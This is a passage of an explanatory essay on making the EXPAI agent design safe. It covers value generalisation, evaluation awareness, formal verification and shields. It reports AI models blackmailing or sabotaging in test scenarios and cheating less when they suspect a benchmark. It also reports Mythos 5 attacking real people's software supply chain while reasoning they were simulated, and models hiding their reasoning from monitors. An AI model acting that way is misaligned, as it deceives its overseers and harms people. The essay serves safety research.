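If testers cannot cover every situation, one can hope that the agent will generalize from the situations its teachers do cover. Nobody has measured how well an EXPAI agent generalizes values. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn by adjusting billions of numbers at once instead of adding granules, so it is only a rough guide to EXPAI.

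In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional scenarios. The scenarios offered a tempting opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame a person for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word.

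| Training material | Size | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

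Ten thousand examples of resisting almost the same temptation as in the test had surprisingly little effect. The examples worked much better when they included good reasons. The advice to users was the most effective for its size, even though it looked least like the test, since the person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. The quality of the advice also mattered, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the company's published principles.

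The models in the last two rows of the table have the same score, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated audit, which used situations unlike those in the scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits, and they warn that such training makes remaining problems harder to detect. They had seen this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

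A teacher who follows Test Theory should therefore keep some tests out of the lessons. Repeatedly testing an agent and teaching it whatever it got wrong will raise its scores whether or not it has learned anything general. By the third or fourth round, only tests that nobody has used for teaching are informative.

What an agent learns from examples also depends on what it has already learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents that discussed how an AI should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. Developers can therefore use such documents to influence what a model learns from examples, but training that worked for one agent may not work for another.

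OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt to shape a model with documents about good and bad AI behaviour, with less encouraging results. The effects tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

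Teaching can produce good behaviour in situations the teachers did not anticipate, but nobody can yet predict reliably when it will. Teachers have to test for it, so the limits of testing apply here too.

### Agents that suspect a test

Test Theory schedules testing before the agent becomes capable of deception. This might work for an agent that grows from a small seed and knows only what its teachers have shown it. It doesn't suit large language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text before anyone begins to teach them how to behave. That text includes stories about deception and articles about AI safety tests, so the models already know a good deal about tests when the testing starts.

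Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body that examines new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

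Wondering whether something is a test isn't deception, and a model that wonders may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. But if it behaves differently, testers need to know how much evidence they lose. In the worst case, an agent always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, only 120 out of 3,000 tests provide evidence about its normal behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If it suspects every test, the bound is 100%, however many tests it passes.

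The evidence on how close current models are to this worst case is mixed, and some of it points in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, improving its performance if the stated purpose was correct and worsening it if the purpose was wrong. For instance, a model might ignore a restriction because it believes the test measures persistence, when the test really measures respect for the restriction.

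In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an informal experiment that found the more worrying pattern in a different model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task. It may also conflict less with Hsu and Arnesen's findings than it seems to, because the word "behaviour" hints at what the test is for, as well as revealing that it is a test.

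Models can also be wrong about what is real. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

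If an agent suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe. Testing can still expose an unsafe agent, because bad behaviour is stronger evidence. An agent that harms people it believes are simulated would also harm real people if it mistook them for simulated ones.

### Varying the tests and looking inside the agent

Testers can make tests harder for models to recognise by using real tasks, changing the details, and removing clues such as implausible names or a conveniently unlocked door. Petri, a tool Anthropic uses for automated audits, gained more realistic tests and 70 new scenarios in January 2026. Such changes help, but models are also getting better at noticing clues.

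Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulations of real use, and audits in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour. Agreement between such methods is stronger evidence than a higher score on any one of them, unless they all share a weakness. If an agent can recognise both the fixed tests and the audits, for example, their agreement adds little evidence.

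Researchers can also examine what happens inside the agent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda explains that this happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of internal activity associated with this recognition and suppressed them while the tests ran. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, but no more than its predecessors had.

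Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios. The training plausibly gave it practice in both recognising such scenarios and behaving well in them, which would explain why its good behaviour carried over so poorly.

The braking robot's granules would be easier to inspect than a language model, because a tester could look for one that predicts when a teacher is watching. This is an advantage of the EXPAI design, but an agent with millions of granules might represent the same knowledge in a combination of many that each look harmless.

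Internal evidence from language models is still hard to interpret. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody knows how far to adjust the test results. Suppressing an internal pattern may affect more than the agent's awareness of tests, and it may not remove that awareness if the agent also represents it in ways the researchers have not found.

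A model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes at most. A model with this ability could also work out that it is being tested and leave no sign of this in its written reasoning.

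Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use avoids some of these problems, since an agent is less likely to treat real work as a test. Real use also provides far more trials than a laboratory could. A company that reviewed a million real tasks and found no serious failures could put the failure rate below about three in a million, provided its reviewers would have noticed every failure. But the agent is already in use while this evidence is collected, so a serious failure would cause real harm.

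## Which parts of an experience-based agent can be verified?

Testing cannot rule out very rare failures, so proof would be most valuable for the parts of an agent that must work every time. Steunebrink and colleagues write that parts of an EXPAI implementation may be amenable to formal verification, but they don't name any. Their design does contain several parts that stay the same however much the agent learns, and the table lists six, each with a theorem that someone could try to prove. The list is reconstructed from the design, with details taken from the prototype, AERA, where the 2016 paper leaves a mechanism open.

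| Part | A theorem someone could prove |
|---|---|
| Controller | Every command it sends goes back, through granules in the agent's memory, to a drive or a curiosity goal |
| Drives | Nothing the agent computes deletes or rewrites a drive |
| Trial period for new granules | Every subgoal came from a granule whose confidence had reached the threshold when the controller issued the subgoal |
| Routines that add, delete and compress | Adding a granule leaves the others unchanged; the agent deletes only granules that are unreliable or long unused; a compressed granule gives the same answers on the recorded cases as the granules it replaces |
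| Constraint matcher, which compares the agent's record of the world with its constraints | If the record matches a constraint, the matcher raises an alarm |
| Scheduler, which decides what the computer works on next | The constraint matcher finishes within 3 ms of the time it is due, however busy the agent is |

All six are machine properties of fixed code, and they suit proof well because they depend little on the world. But an agent could satisfy all of them and still do harm.

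### What the theorems would leave open

The theorem about the controller guarantees where commands come from, but it does not guarantee that the granules behind them are correct. If the robot does something unwanted, an investigator can trace the command to particular granules and be sure that nothing else sent it.

Proving that the controller chooses correctly between competing subgoals would first require a rule for combining their value and confidence. The controller in the 2016 paper compares subgoals on both, but the paper gives no such rule. Suppose one subgoal has value 10 and confidence 0.6, and another has value 7 and confidence 0.9. A controller that multiplies the two numbers would choose the second, by 6.3 to 6, while one that uses confidence only to break ties would choose the first.

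For the drives, the theorem needs an exception, because people must be able to revise them while the agent is running. The guarantee is then only as good as the protection of the interface they use. The theorem should also cover the top-level models that connect drives to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. Programmers add these models because a drive in AERA can be something that no sensor detects, such as "keep operating successfully". If the agent deleted such a model, the drive would stay in memory but would no longer guide anything. Nivel and colleagues say that the management of motivations must be off limits to rewriting, which would presumably include these models. The theorem would also have to cover the priorities of the drives, which AERA can lower when it is short of computing power.

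Even the extended theorem assumes that only the program's own instructions can change the memory. A robot with arms could open its casing and replace the memory chip, or type new drives on the operator's keyboard. Since careful programming cannot prevent this, Steunebrink and colleagues rely on Test Theory to find out whether the agent understands its drives and has come to value them. Engineers can also keep the computer that stores the drives out of the robot's reach, but whether they have succeeded is an empirical question.

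The constraint matcher can work perfectly and still miss a violation, because it checks only the agent's record. The 2016 paper notes that a violated constraint "may or may not be sensed". If the camera is dirty, for example, the agent's drive to keep its knowledge up to date does not help.

AERA can also miss an event that it expected. If it has not detected the event by the deadline, it records that the event did not happen. Nivel and colleagues point out that the event may have happened, and that AERA may have cancelled the job that would have processed the evidence. AERA therefore gives the record a likelihood instead of treating it as certain. An overloaded robot could still record that nobody entered the corridor because it never processed the camera image of someone doing so. The matcher would then correctly report that no constraint was violated in the record.

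The part about additions is probably the easiest to prove for the learning routines. If each granule has its own place in memory, the routine only has to write to an empty one. This protects what the agent knows but not how it acts, since a new granule that passes its trial can outbid an old one. The part about deletion lets the robot forget about ice over the summer. A stricter rule would forbid the agent to delete any granule that predicts a constraint violation, and a proof could show that the routine obeys it. However, the agent would need more memory and would keep some false alarms for ever.

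The part of the theorem about compression covers only recorded cases. The general rule about buses to Reykjavik University agrees with the two number 19 buses the system has seen, but the theorem does not cover other buses.

AERA departs furthest from normal practice in its scheduler. Engineers who build real-time control systems usually prove in advance that every job will run on time. Nivel and colleagues do not expect such a proof for AERA, which ranks its jobs by expected value and may delay or drop them. A proof could still cover a few essential jobs. Suppose the constraint matcher needs at most 2 ms and has priority over all other jobs. AERA does not interrupt a job once it has begun, but if no other job takes longer than 1 ms, the matcher starts at most 1 ms late and finishes within 3 ms of when it was due to start.

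AERA's small units of knowledge help here. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, Thórisson says the units should be small enough for their execution time to be "highly consistent and predictable". But the matcher's running time also needs a limit. If it compares 20 constraints with every stored fact, it makes 20,000 comparisons when there are 1,000 facts and two million when there are 100,000. The proof would need a limit on how many facts the matcher checks, and somebody would have to decide which ones it can safely ignore.

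Writing the scheduler's rules in a formal language could expose errors before anyone proved anything. Nivel and colleagues say that the urgency of a goal becomes zero when its deadline has passed. Their formula, however, is

urgency = 1 − (time left)/(longest time left of any input + U),

where U is a positive constant and the time left counts as zero after the deadline. An expired goal therefore has an urgency of 1, the highest possible value. AERA's code may handle this correctly, but someone who verified it against the published formula would be proving that it puts expired goals first.

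### A proof by induction

The trial-period rule is a good one to prove in full because it is simple and concerns the moment when learned knowledge begins to influence action. The proof uses the illustrative confidence formula, successes/(trials + 8), and the threshold of 0.6.

The agent has a store of granules, each with its number of successes and trials, and a log of the subgoals it has issued. In each step it does one of five things:

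- It makes a prediction.
- It records whether an earlier prediction came true.
- It adds a granule.
- It deletes a granule.
- It asks the controller for a subgoal.

When the agent requests a subgoal, the controller picks a granule and calculates its confidence. If the confidence is at least 0.6, the controller issues the subgoal and logs it with the granule and the confidence. Otherwise it does nothing.

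The invariant is that every subgoal in the log came from a granule whose confidence was at least 0.6 when the controller issued the subgoal. At the start the log is empty, so the invariant holds. Now assume it holds before some step. The first four kinds of step do not touch the log. They may change a granule's confidence or remove the granule, but they cannot change what its confidence was when the controller issued the subgoal. The fifth kind adds an entry only if the comparison has just succeeded, so the new entry also satisfies the invariant. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of steps.

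The proof does not depend on what the granules are about or where the agent has been, so it also covers granules the agent has not yet formed, such as a future one about wet floors.

Trying to prove the rule also shows that the design has to specify the seed's starting confidence. A granule in the seed has no trials yet, so its confidence is 0/8 = 0, and under this rule a new agent could never issue a subgoal. The theorem would then hold trivially, because the agent would never do anything. Designers therefore have to credit the seed with successes it has not had, for instance 12 out of 12.

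AERA must also make the comparison and issue the subgoal in a single step, because it runs many jobs in parallel. Suppose that one job reads a confidence of 12/20 = 0.6. Another job then records a failed prediction, which lowers the confidence to 12/21, or about 0.57, but the first job issues the subgoal anyway. The invariant is now false. Programmers can prevent this with a lock that makes the second job wait.

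Finally, the agent must not be able to lower the threshold too far. AERA's models can change two of the system's thresholds by issuing internal commands, just as they issue commands to a motor. If an EXPAI agent could lower its threshold to 0.1, a granule with a single correct prediction would pass, because its confidence is 1/9. A theorem about "the threshold in force at the time" would remain true but would give no protection. The designers need to set a minimum that no internal command can change and include it in the theorem.

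A subgoal can pass the controller's check and still be unsafe. The granule for starting to brake at 2 m has been correct 100 times on dry floors, so its confidence is about 0.93. On a wet floor, the controller still issues the subgoal because this number is above 0.6. The log entry is correct, but the robot hits the obstacle. The theorem applies only to the granule's record, which contains no wet floors.

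### Compiling granules into machine code

The proof treats granules as data that a fixed program reads. Steunebrink and colleagues also allow the agent to compile reliable granules into native code, which the processor runs directly. Nivel and colleagues planned to use this compilation to help AERA handle larger tasks, and describe the compiled code as faster but more rigid.

Compilation could break the proof by freezing a granule's confidence. Suppose the agent compiles a granule that has been right 15 times out of 15 and has a confidence of 15/23, or about 0.65. The floor then changes, and the granule fails three times in a row. Its confidence falls to 15/26, or about 0.58, so the controller would no longer use it for subgoals. But if the compiled version does not look up the current confidence, it will keep issuing subgoals.

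A compiled granule could also do things that are not on the list of five steps, and the induction depends on that list being complete. Native code can write to any memory the hardware lets it reach, which might include the log, the threshold or the drives. An error in the agent's compiler would be enough to cause this, even without bad intent.

Designers could keep the proof by restricting compiled code to proposing subgoals. The fixed controller would check the current confidence of every granule that went into the code before deciding whether to issue the subgoal. This sacrifices some of the speed that compilation was meant to gain, and it works only if the operating system prevents the compiled code from writing to the controller's memory.

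The proof should come from outside the running agent. In MIRI's 2013 interview, Steunebrink pointed out that automated reasoning usually assumes that the data stays the same during the reasoning. This assumption fails for a program that reasons about its own running state, because the reasoning changes that state. An engineer who proves something about the fixed controller, or a checker that examines a frozen copy of newly compiled code, avoids this problem.

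### Has anyone verified an agent like this?

There appears to be no published verification of AERA or of Replicode, the programming language its developers use to write its models. *Replicode* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2013) specifies the language in 101 pages, and would be a natural starting point for a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. The documentation for OpenAERA, the open-source version of AERA, has a table showing which of the system's functions its developers have demonstrated, visualised, commented in the code or described in a design document, but it has no column for proof.

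Some of the gaps in this table matter for safety. None of the five entries on "anti-goals", which appear to be goals that something should not happen, is marked as demonstrated. Neither is the resolution of conflicts between a prediction that something will happen and a prediction that it won't. EXPAI defines a constraint as a goal aimed at the negative of a state, so these functions are close to what a constraint needs.

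Replicode's documentation also warns new users about unintuitive behaviour. For example, a number times a duration gives a number, but a duration times a number gives a duration. Anyone who relied on common sense to translate the language into mathematics would get this wrong, and would then prove theorems about a slightly different language.

Researchers have gone further with ACT-R and Soar, two older cognitive architectures, which are general frameworks for building programs that reason, remember and act. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier efforts. One team translated ACT-R models into timed automata, a kind of state machine with clocks, and could then search automatically for deadlocks and incorrect rules. Another project translated Soar agents, including their reinforcement learning, into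 the input language of nuXmv, a model checker. A model checker determines whether a property holds in every state a model can reach.

Ganeriwala and colleagues built three small agents in both architectures. One eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, one recalls which person was in which place, and one measures out 2 litres with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. They translated the agents for nuXmv by hand, which they found tedious and error-prone, but did not run the automated verification. The jug puzzle has only 4 × 6 = 24 combinations of whole litres, so a model checker could check them all in an instant. This would be worth doing because Ganeriwala and colleagues warn that their ACT-R agent may loop.

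They also left out learning, including Soar's "chunking", which turns a piece of successful reasoning into a new rule and so resembles EXPAI's compression. This limits what the work can show about an agent that keeps changing, because if a proof depends on the agent's particular rules, someone has to repeat it whenever the agent learns a new one. The induction above avoids this problem by allowing the store to contain any granules, so it can establish only properties that do not depend on the granules' content.

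### Does explicit logic make an agent more predictable?

In the 2014 interview, Thórisson made the broader claim that AERA does not have the same kind of unpredictability as a neural network given inputs unlike the few it was trained on. His reason was that AERA uses "explicit deterministic logic", so people can "open the hood" and look inside, whereas the workings of neural networks are largely impenetrable. He qualified the claim by saying that the research was still in progress and that the system was "seemingly predictable".

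The claim is strongest for explaining what an agent has already done. Whenever an AERA model makes a prediction, the system records the model, its input and its output. An investigator can follow these records step by step, and a proof about the controller could establish that they are complete. A neural network has no comparable record, because each of its answers depends on very many weights at once.

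Predicting what the agent will do next is harder. Nivel and colleagues expect a deployed AERA system to have thousands of models. Even 1,000 models allow up to 10¹⁵ possible chains of five, so a person who could read every model in a few days still couldn't read every chain.

Determinism does not distinguish AERA from a neural network either, since a network with fixed weights is also a fixed calculation. In fact, the 2013 report, which Thórisson co-wrote, describes systems like AERA as "essentially non-deterministic" because they may act differently when a situation recurs, having learned something in between.

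Thórisson also argued that ordinary hand-written software is fragile because its mistakes may show up only in rare combinations of circumstances. This is true, but AERA's executive, the fixed part that runs the models, is also hand-written software. OpenAERA's documentation directs programmers to its C++ files. An error in the executive could affect everything the agent has learned.

A granule learned only from dry floors gives the wrong braking distance on the wet floor, as a network trained on dry floors might. AERA can later learn the condition under which the granule fails, and people can read that condition. So explicit logic makes the agent easier to inspect and its fixed parts easier to verify, but the interview gives little reason to think it makes the agent's behaviour more predictable in unfamiliar situations.

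### The kernel and the compiler

Every theorem about the controller relies on the software underneath it. The operating-system kernel restricts which parts of memory each program can write to, and a compiler translates the controller's human-readable source code into instructions for the processor. An error in either could invalidate a proof about the source code.

The seL4 kernel shows that people can verify this layer, and how much work that used to take. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced the first complete proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. The proof took around 20 person-years, including developing reusable tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took just over two. The work uncovered 144 defects in the C code that earlier testing had missed.

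For an EXPAI agent, the kernel's most useful property is that programs cannot write to memory without permission. Designers could put the controller, the drives and the threshold in one compartment and the compiled granules in another, so that an error in a compiled granule could not overwrite a drive.

The guarantee still depends on the assumptions about hardware, assembly code and start-up code described earlier. The developers also assume that devices which can access memory without going through the processor are trustworthy or under control. This assumption matters in a robot because a camera or network card may have such access.

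A kernel also cannot check whether the messages it delivers are safe. If a compiled granule has permission to propose subgoals, the kernel will deliver a dangerous proposal as reliably as a sensible one. Sleight, Steunebrink's experimental system for self-modifying code, has the same limitation. According to Steunebrink, a program running on it can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the underlying virtual machine.

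Compilers can introduce errors. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that every C compiler they tested on large numbers of randomly generated programs translated some valid programs incorrectly. One of these compilers was CompCert. Its developers had proved most of it correct, and the errors were all in parts that the proof did not cover. The seL4 team deals with compiler errors differently, by proving that the kernel's binary code matches its source.

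Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, suggested extending this approach to AI. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) paraphrased, he imagined an agent that uses whatever works for vision and movement, but whose central decision-making component is a relatively small program with a rigorous proof. He based this design on seL4, which runs beneath unverified drivers. He thought that within a couple of decades such a component might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4.

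If "a few" means three, the core would have 8.7 million lines. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, verifying it would take about 20,000 person-years, so the idea depended on proofs that required much less labor.

EXPAI only partly fits the picture. Its small fixed core is a procedure for applying granules, and most of what matters for a decision is in the granules. Muehlhauser also noted that a verified core would leave open which values the AI should have once it is smarter than people.

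### What machine-written proofs change

Since 2025, AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce. For a benchmark published that year, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded in 44% in Verus, a system for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the proof's author usually has to supply more of the detail.

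Much harder proofs soon followed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would have taken people 1,700 person-years to write at the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used further computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared within a week of it.

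To know that the theorem is true without reading 17 million lines, people needed a reliable checker and a correct statement of the theorem, which takes only a few lines and uses definitions that mathematicians have examined for a long time. There is no such statement for an agent's safety. Whoever verifies a robot has to write the specification, usually for the first time, and the proof doesn't protect against mistakes in that specification.

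A small mistake in the specification can make a proven program unsafe. Suppose the specification requires the robot to brake when the reported gap is no larger than the braking distance, but the sensor reports centimetres and the braking distance is in metres. At 4 m/s, where the braking distance is 2 m, the robot brakes only when it is 2 cm from the obstacle and hits it at almost full speed. An AI system could prove that the program meets this specification as easily as it could prove the correct version.

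Jacob Steinhardt, the other participant in the 2014 conversation, had already identified this as the harder problem. Steinhardt said researchers were fairly good at proving that a program met a formal requirement, but much worse at finding formal requirements that matched what people intuitively want. Few worked on it because it was known to be hard and nobody saw a good approach. Steinhardt thought a way to measure progress would attract more researchers.

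VERINA, another benchmark from 2025, measures part of this by testing how well language models write specifications, programs and proofs. The best model at the time got about half of the specifications right but completed fewer than one proof in 20. However, a checker can reject a bad proof automatically, so an AI system can try again until it succeeds. Judging whether a specification was right required reference answers that people had prepared, and nobody has those for a new kind of agent.

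One possible shortcut is to extract the specification from something that already exists. Steinhardt recommended looking at Daikon, a tool that watches a program run and suggests properties that always held. If Daikon watched the robot on dry floors, it might suggest that the robot always stops within 2 m of braking. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) considers source code instead. Its example is payment software from an open-source application for merchants, and it includes models of what happens after a crash, with stale data, or when there are two attempts. In such cases the code determines what the program will do, but someone still has to say what it should do, such as whether it may ever charge a customer twice.

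People can at least test whether a specification is too weak. They can remove the comparison with the threshold from the controller and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the comparison. They can also ask for an example of a run that meets the specification and in which the agent does something useful, to check that the specification isn't one only an inactive agent can meet. When proofs take little effort, a computer can repeat these tests hundreds of times. But the tests only find mistakes that somebody has thought to look for.

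### Verification as a filter in an evolutionary search

A 2026 proposal would use formal verification to speed up the search for better programs, including AI agents. In evolution, determining an animal's fitness takes most of its lifetime, whereas before a program even runs, a proof can cover every situation it might encounter. Others can then check the proof quickly without trusting whoever produced it.

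The proposal builds on a working example from cryptography. A verified compiler called Fiat Cryptography turns mathematical descriptions into code, and all the major web browsers use some of its output. Another program, CryptOpt, searches for faster versions of such code. It makes small random changes, such as reordering instructions, times each version on the actual hardware, and keeps the fastest. A checker then confirms that the fastest version computes the same function as the original. The researchers have also proved the checker correct, so nobody has to trust the search.

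No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. The researchers avoided this problem by designing the search and the checker together, so that the search makes only changes that the checker should be able to verify. In principle, a language model could suggest the changes instead, and the checker would reject its mistakes.

CryptOpt uses the original program as an exact specification, so only speed is left to improve. A search for safe agents would have only a list of properties as its specification, and it would exploit anything the list omits. For example, a search for the fastest controller that obeys the rule about the trial period would select one that never issues a subgoal, because that controller satisfies the rule and takes no time. Requiring the controller to be useful would rule this out, but if one variant in a million exploits some other gap, a search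 through ten million will encounter about ten of them.

The proposal also applies to fewer of an agent's qualities than the comparison with evolution suggests. Most of what people want from a robot depends on its surroundings, as an animal's fitness does. A proof can establish how a controller will respond to every possible sensor reading, but not which readings it will get.

The method would suit EXPAI best where the agent compiles granules into native code, because there, as in CryptOpt, the compiled code can be compared with an exact original. A verified checker could accept the compiled version only if it gives the same predictions and subgoals as the granules and still looks up their current confidence. For example, if the granules make the robot brake at 2 m on a wet floor, the compiled code would have to do the same. The agent could then search for faster code without risk of accidentally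 changing its own behaviour.

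## Can a verified check make an unverified learner safe?

Engineers can prove a small component that sits between the learned part of an agent and the motors, and leave the learned part unproved. The learner proposes an action, and the component passes it, blocks it or replaces it with a safer one. The braking robot already works this way, since its last step overrides any other command when the reported gap is too small. An EXPAI agent could have the same step after its controller, so that even a mistaken granule could not cause a command that the check forbids.

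### Governors and simple backups

Jilk calls such a component a deontological governor, after the branch of ethics that judges actions by rules rather than by their results. It receives the history of the agent's inputs and actions and the next proposed action, and passes that action on only if the rules allow it. Otherwise it substitutes a permitted action, which it can find by trying every action in turn. Developers can prove the governor correct once and leave it unchanged while the agent learns. To verify a new version of the agent, they only have to confirm that the governor is still the last step before the motors.

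Most of the difficulty is in writing the rules. They must forbid tampering with the governor, and developers have to revise them whenever a sensor or motor changes. They must also keep the agent out of states where no command can prevent a violation. Suppose the only rule is that a robot's distance from a wall must stay above zero. A robot moving at 4 m/s, 1 m from the wall, has not broken this rule, but it needs 2 m to stop, so a governor with only this rule would intervene too late to prevent the collision.

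The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, avoids dead ends by keeping a simple, trusted controller in reserve. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis supervised by Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified component, which stops it from adding, removing or changing items and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program may need 499,500. The output is correct whatever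 the fast program does, and the same would be true if a person sorted the list in its place.

In physical systems, we can rarely tell at once whether a steering command, for example, is the right one. A Simplex system therefore checks whether the backup controller could still recover the situation after the command, which is easier to determine. If it could, the system allows the command even if it is wrong.

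Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its secondary controller is based on that of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Sha trusts the secondary controller on the basis of experience rather than proof, since airlines had used its control laws for over 25 years.

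Sha lists three things to prove about the design. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, which a verified kernel could ensure. The simple part must run on time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur.

### How to compute a shield

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces a learner's action when the action would break a specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to construct a shield automatically. Their learners use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and adjust to a numerical reward.

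One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The learner controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The computation has four steps:

1. Write the specification as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that enters an error state when something breaks a rule. For the tank, it has to remember how long ago the valve last moved.
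2. Write a second automaton that describes the environment. It can be crude, but it must allow everything the real environment might do. For the tank, it tracks the water level and allows any inflow and outflow within the stated limits.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses actions. The agent loses if it ever breaks the specification.
4. Find every state from which the agent can avoid losing for ever. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these states whatever the environment does next.

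In the last step, the computer works backwards from failure. With one second left before the valve can close, the level must be at most 97 litres, because it may rise by 2. With two seconds left the limit is 95, and with three it is 93. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A check covering only the next second would let the learner open it at 97, and the tank could overflow in the second after that, while the valve was still locked open.

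The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the description could then force a violation.

They also tested shields on a robot in grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, and the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded agents kept to their specifications throughout, while the car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In most of the tests, the shield also made learning faster because the agent spent less time on disastrous actions.

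The Seaquest test left out a hard part of the problem, which is that a real robot's shield has to rely on sensors that may be wrong. In the test, the learner saw only the picture on the screen, but the shield got the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's internal state.

The shield also has to stay in place after training, because the learner may still propose forbidden actions. When the shield replaces a forbidden action, it can give the learner either a penalty or the reward for the replacement. If it gives the reward, training does not discourage the learner from proposing forbidden actions. Even a penalty does not guarantee that the learner will stop.

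A learner that depends on its shield may also spend more time close to the limit than a cautious one would. Suppose the braking robot has learned to drive at 4 m/s until the check applies the brakes 2 m from the obstacle. If the robot can decelerate at only 3.8 m/s² on that floor, instead of the assumed 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. A robot that had learned to brake at 3 m would have stopped in time.

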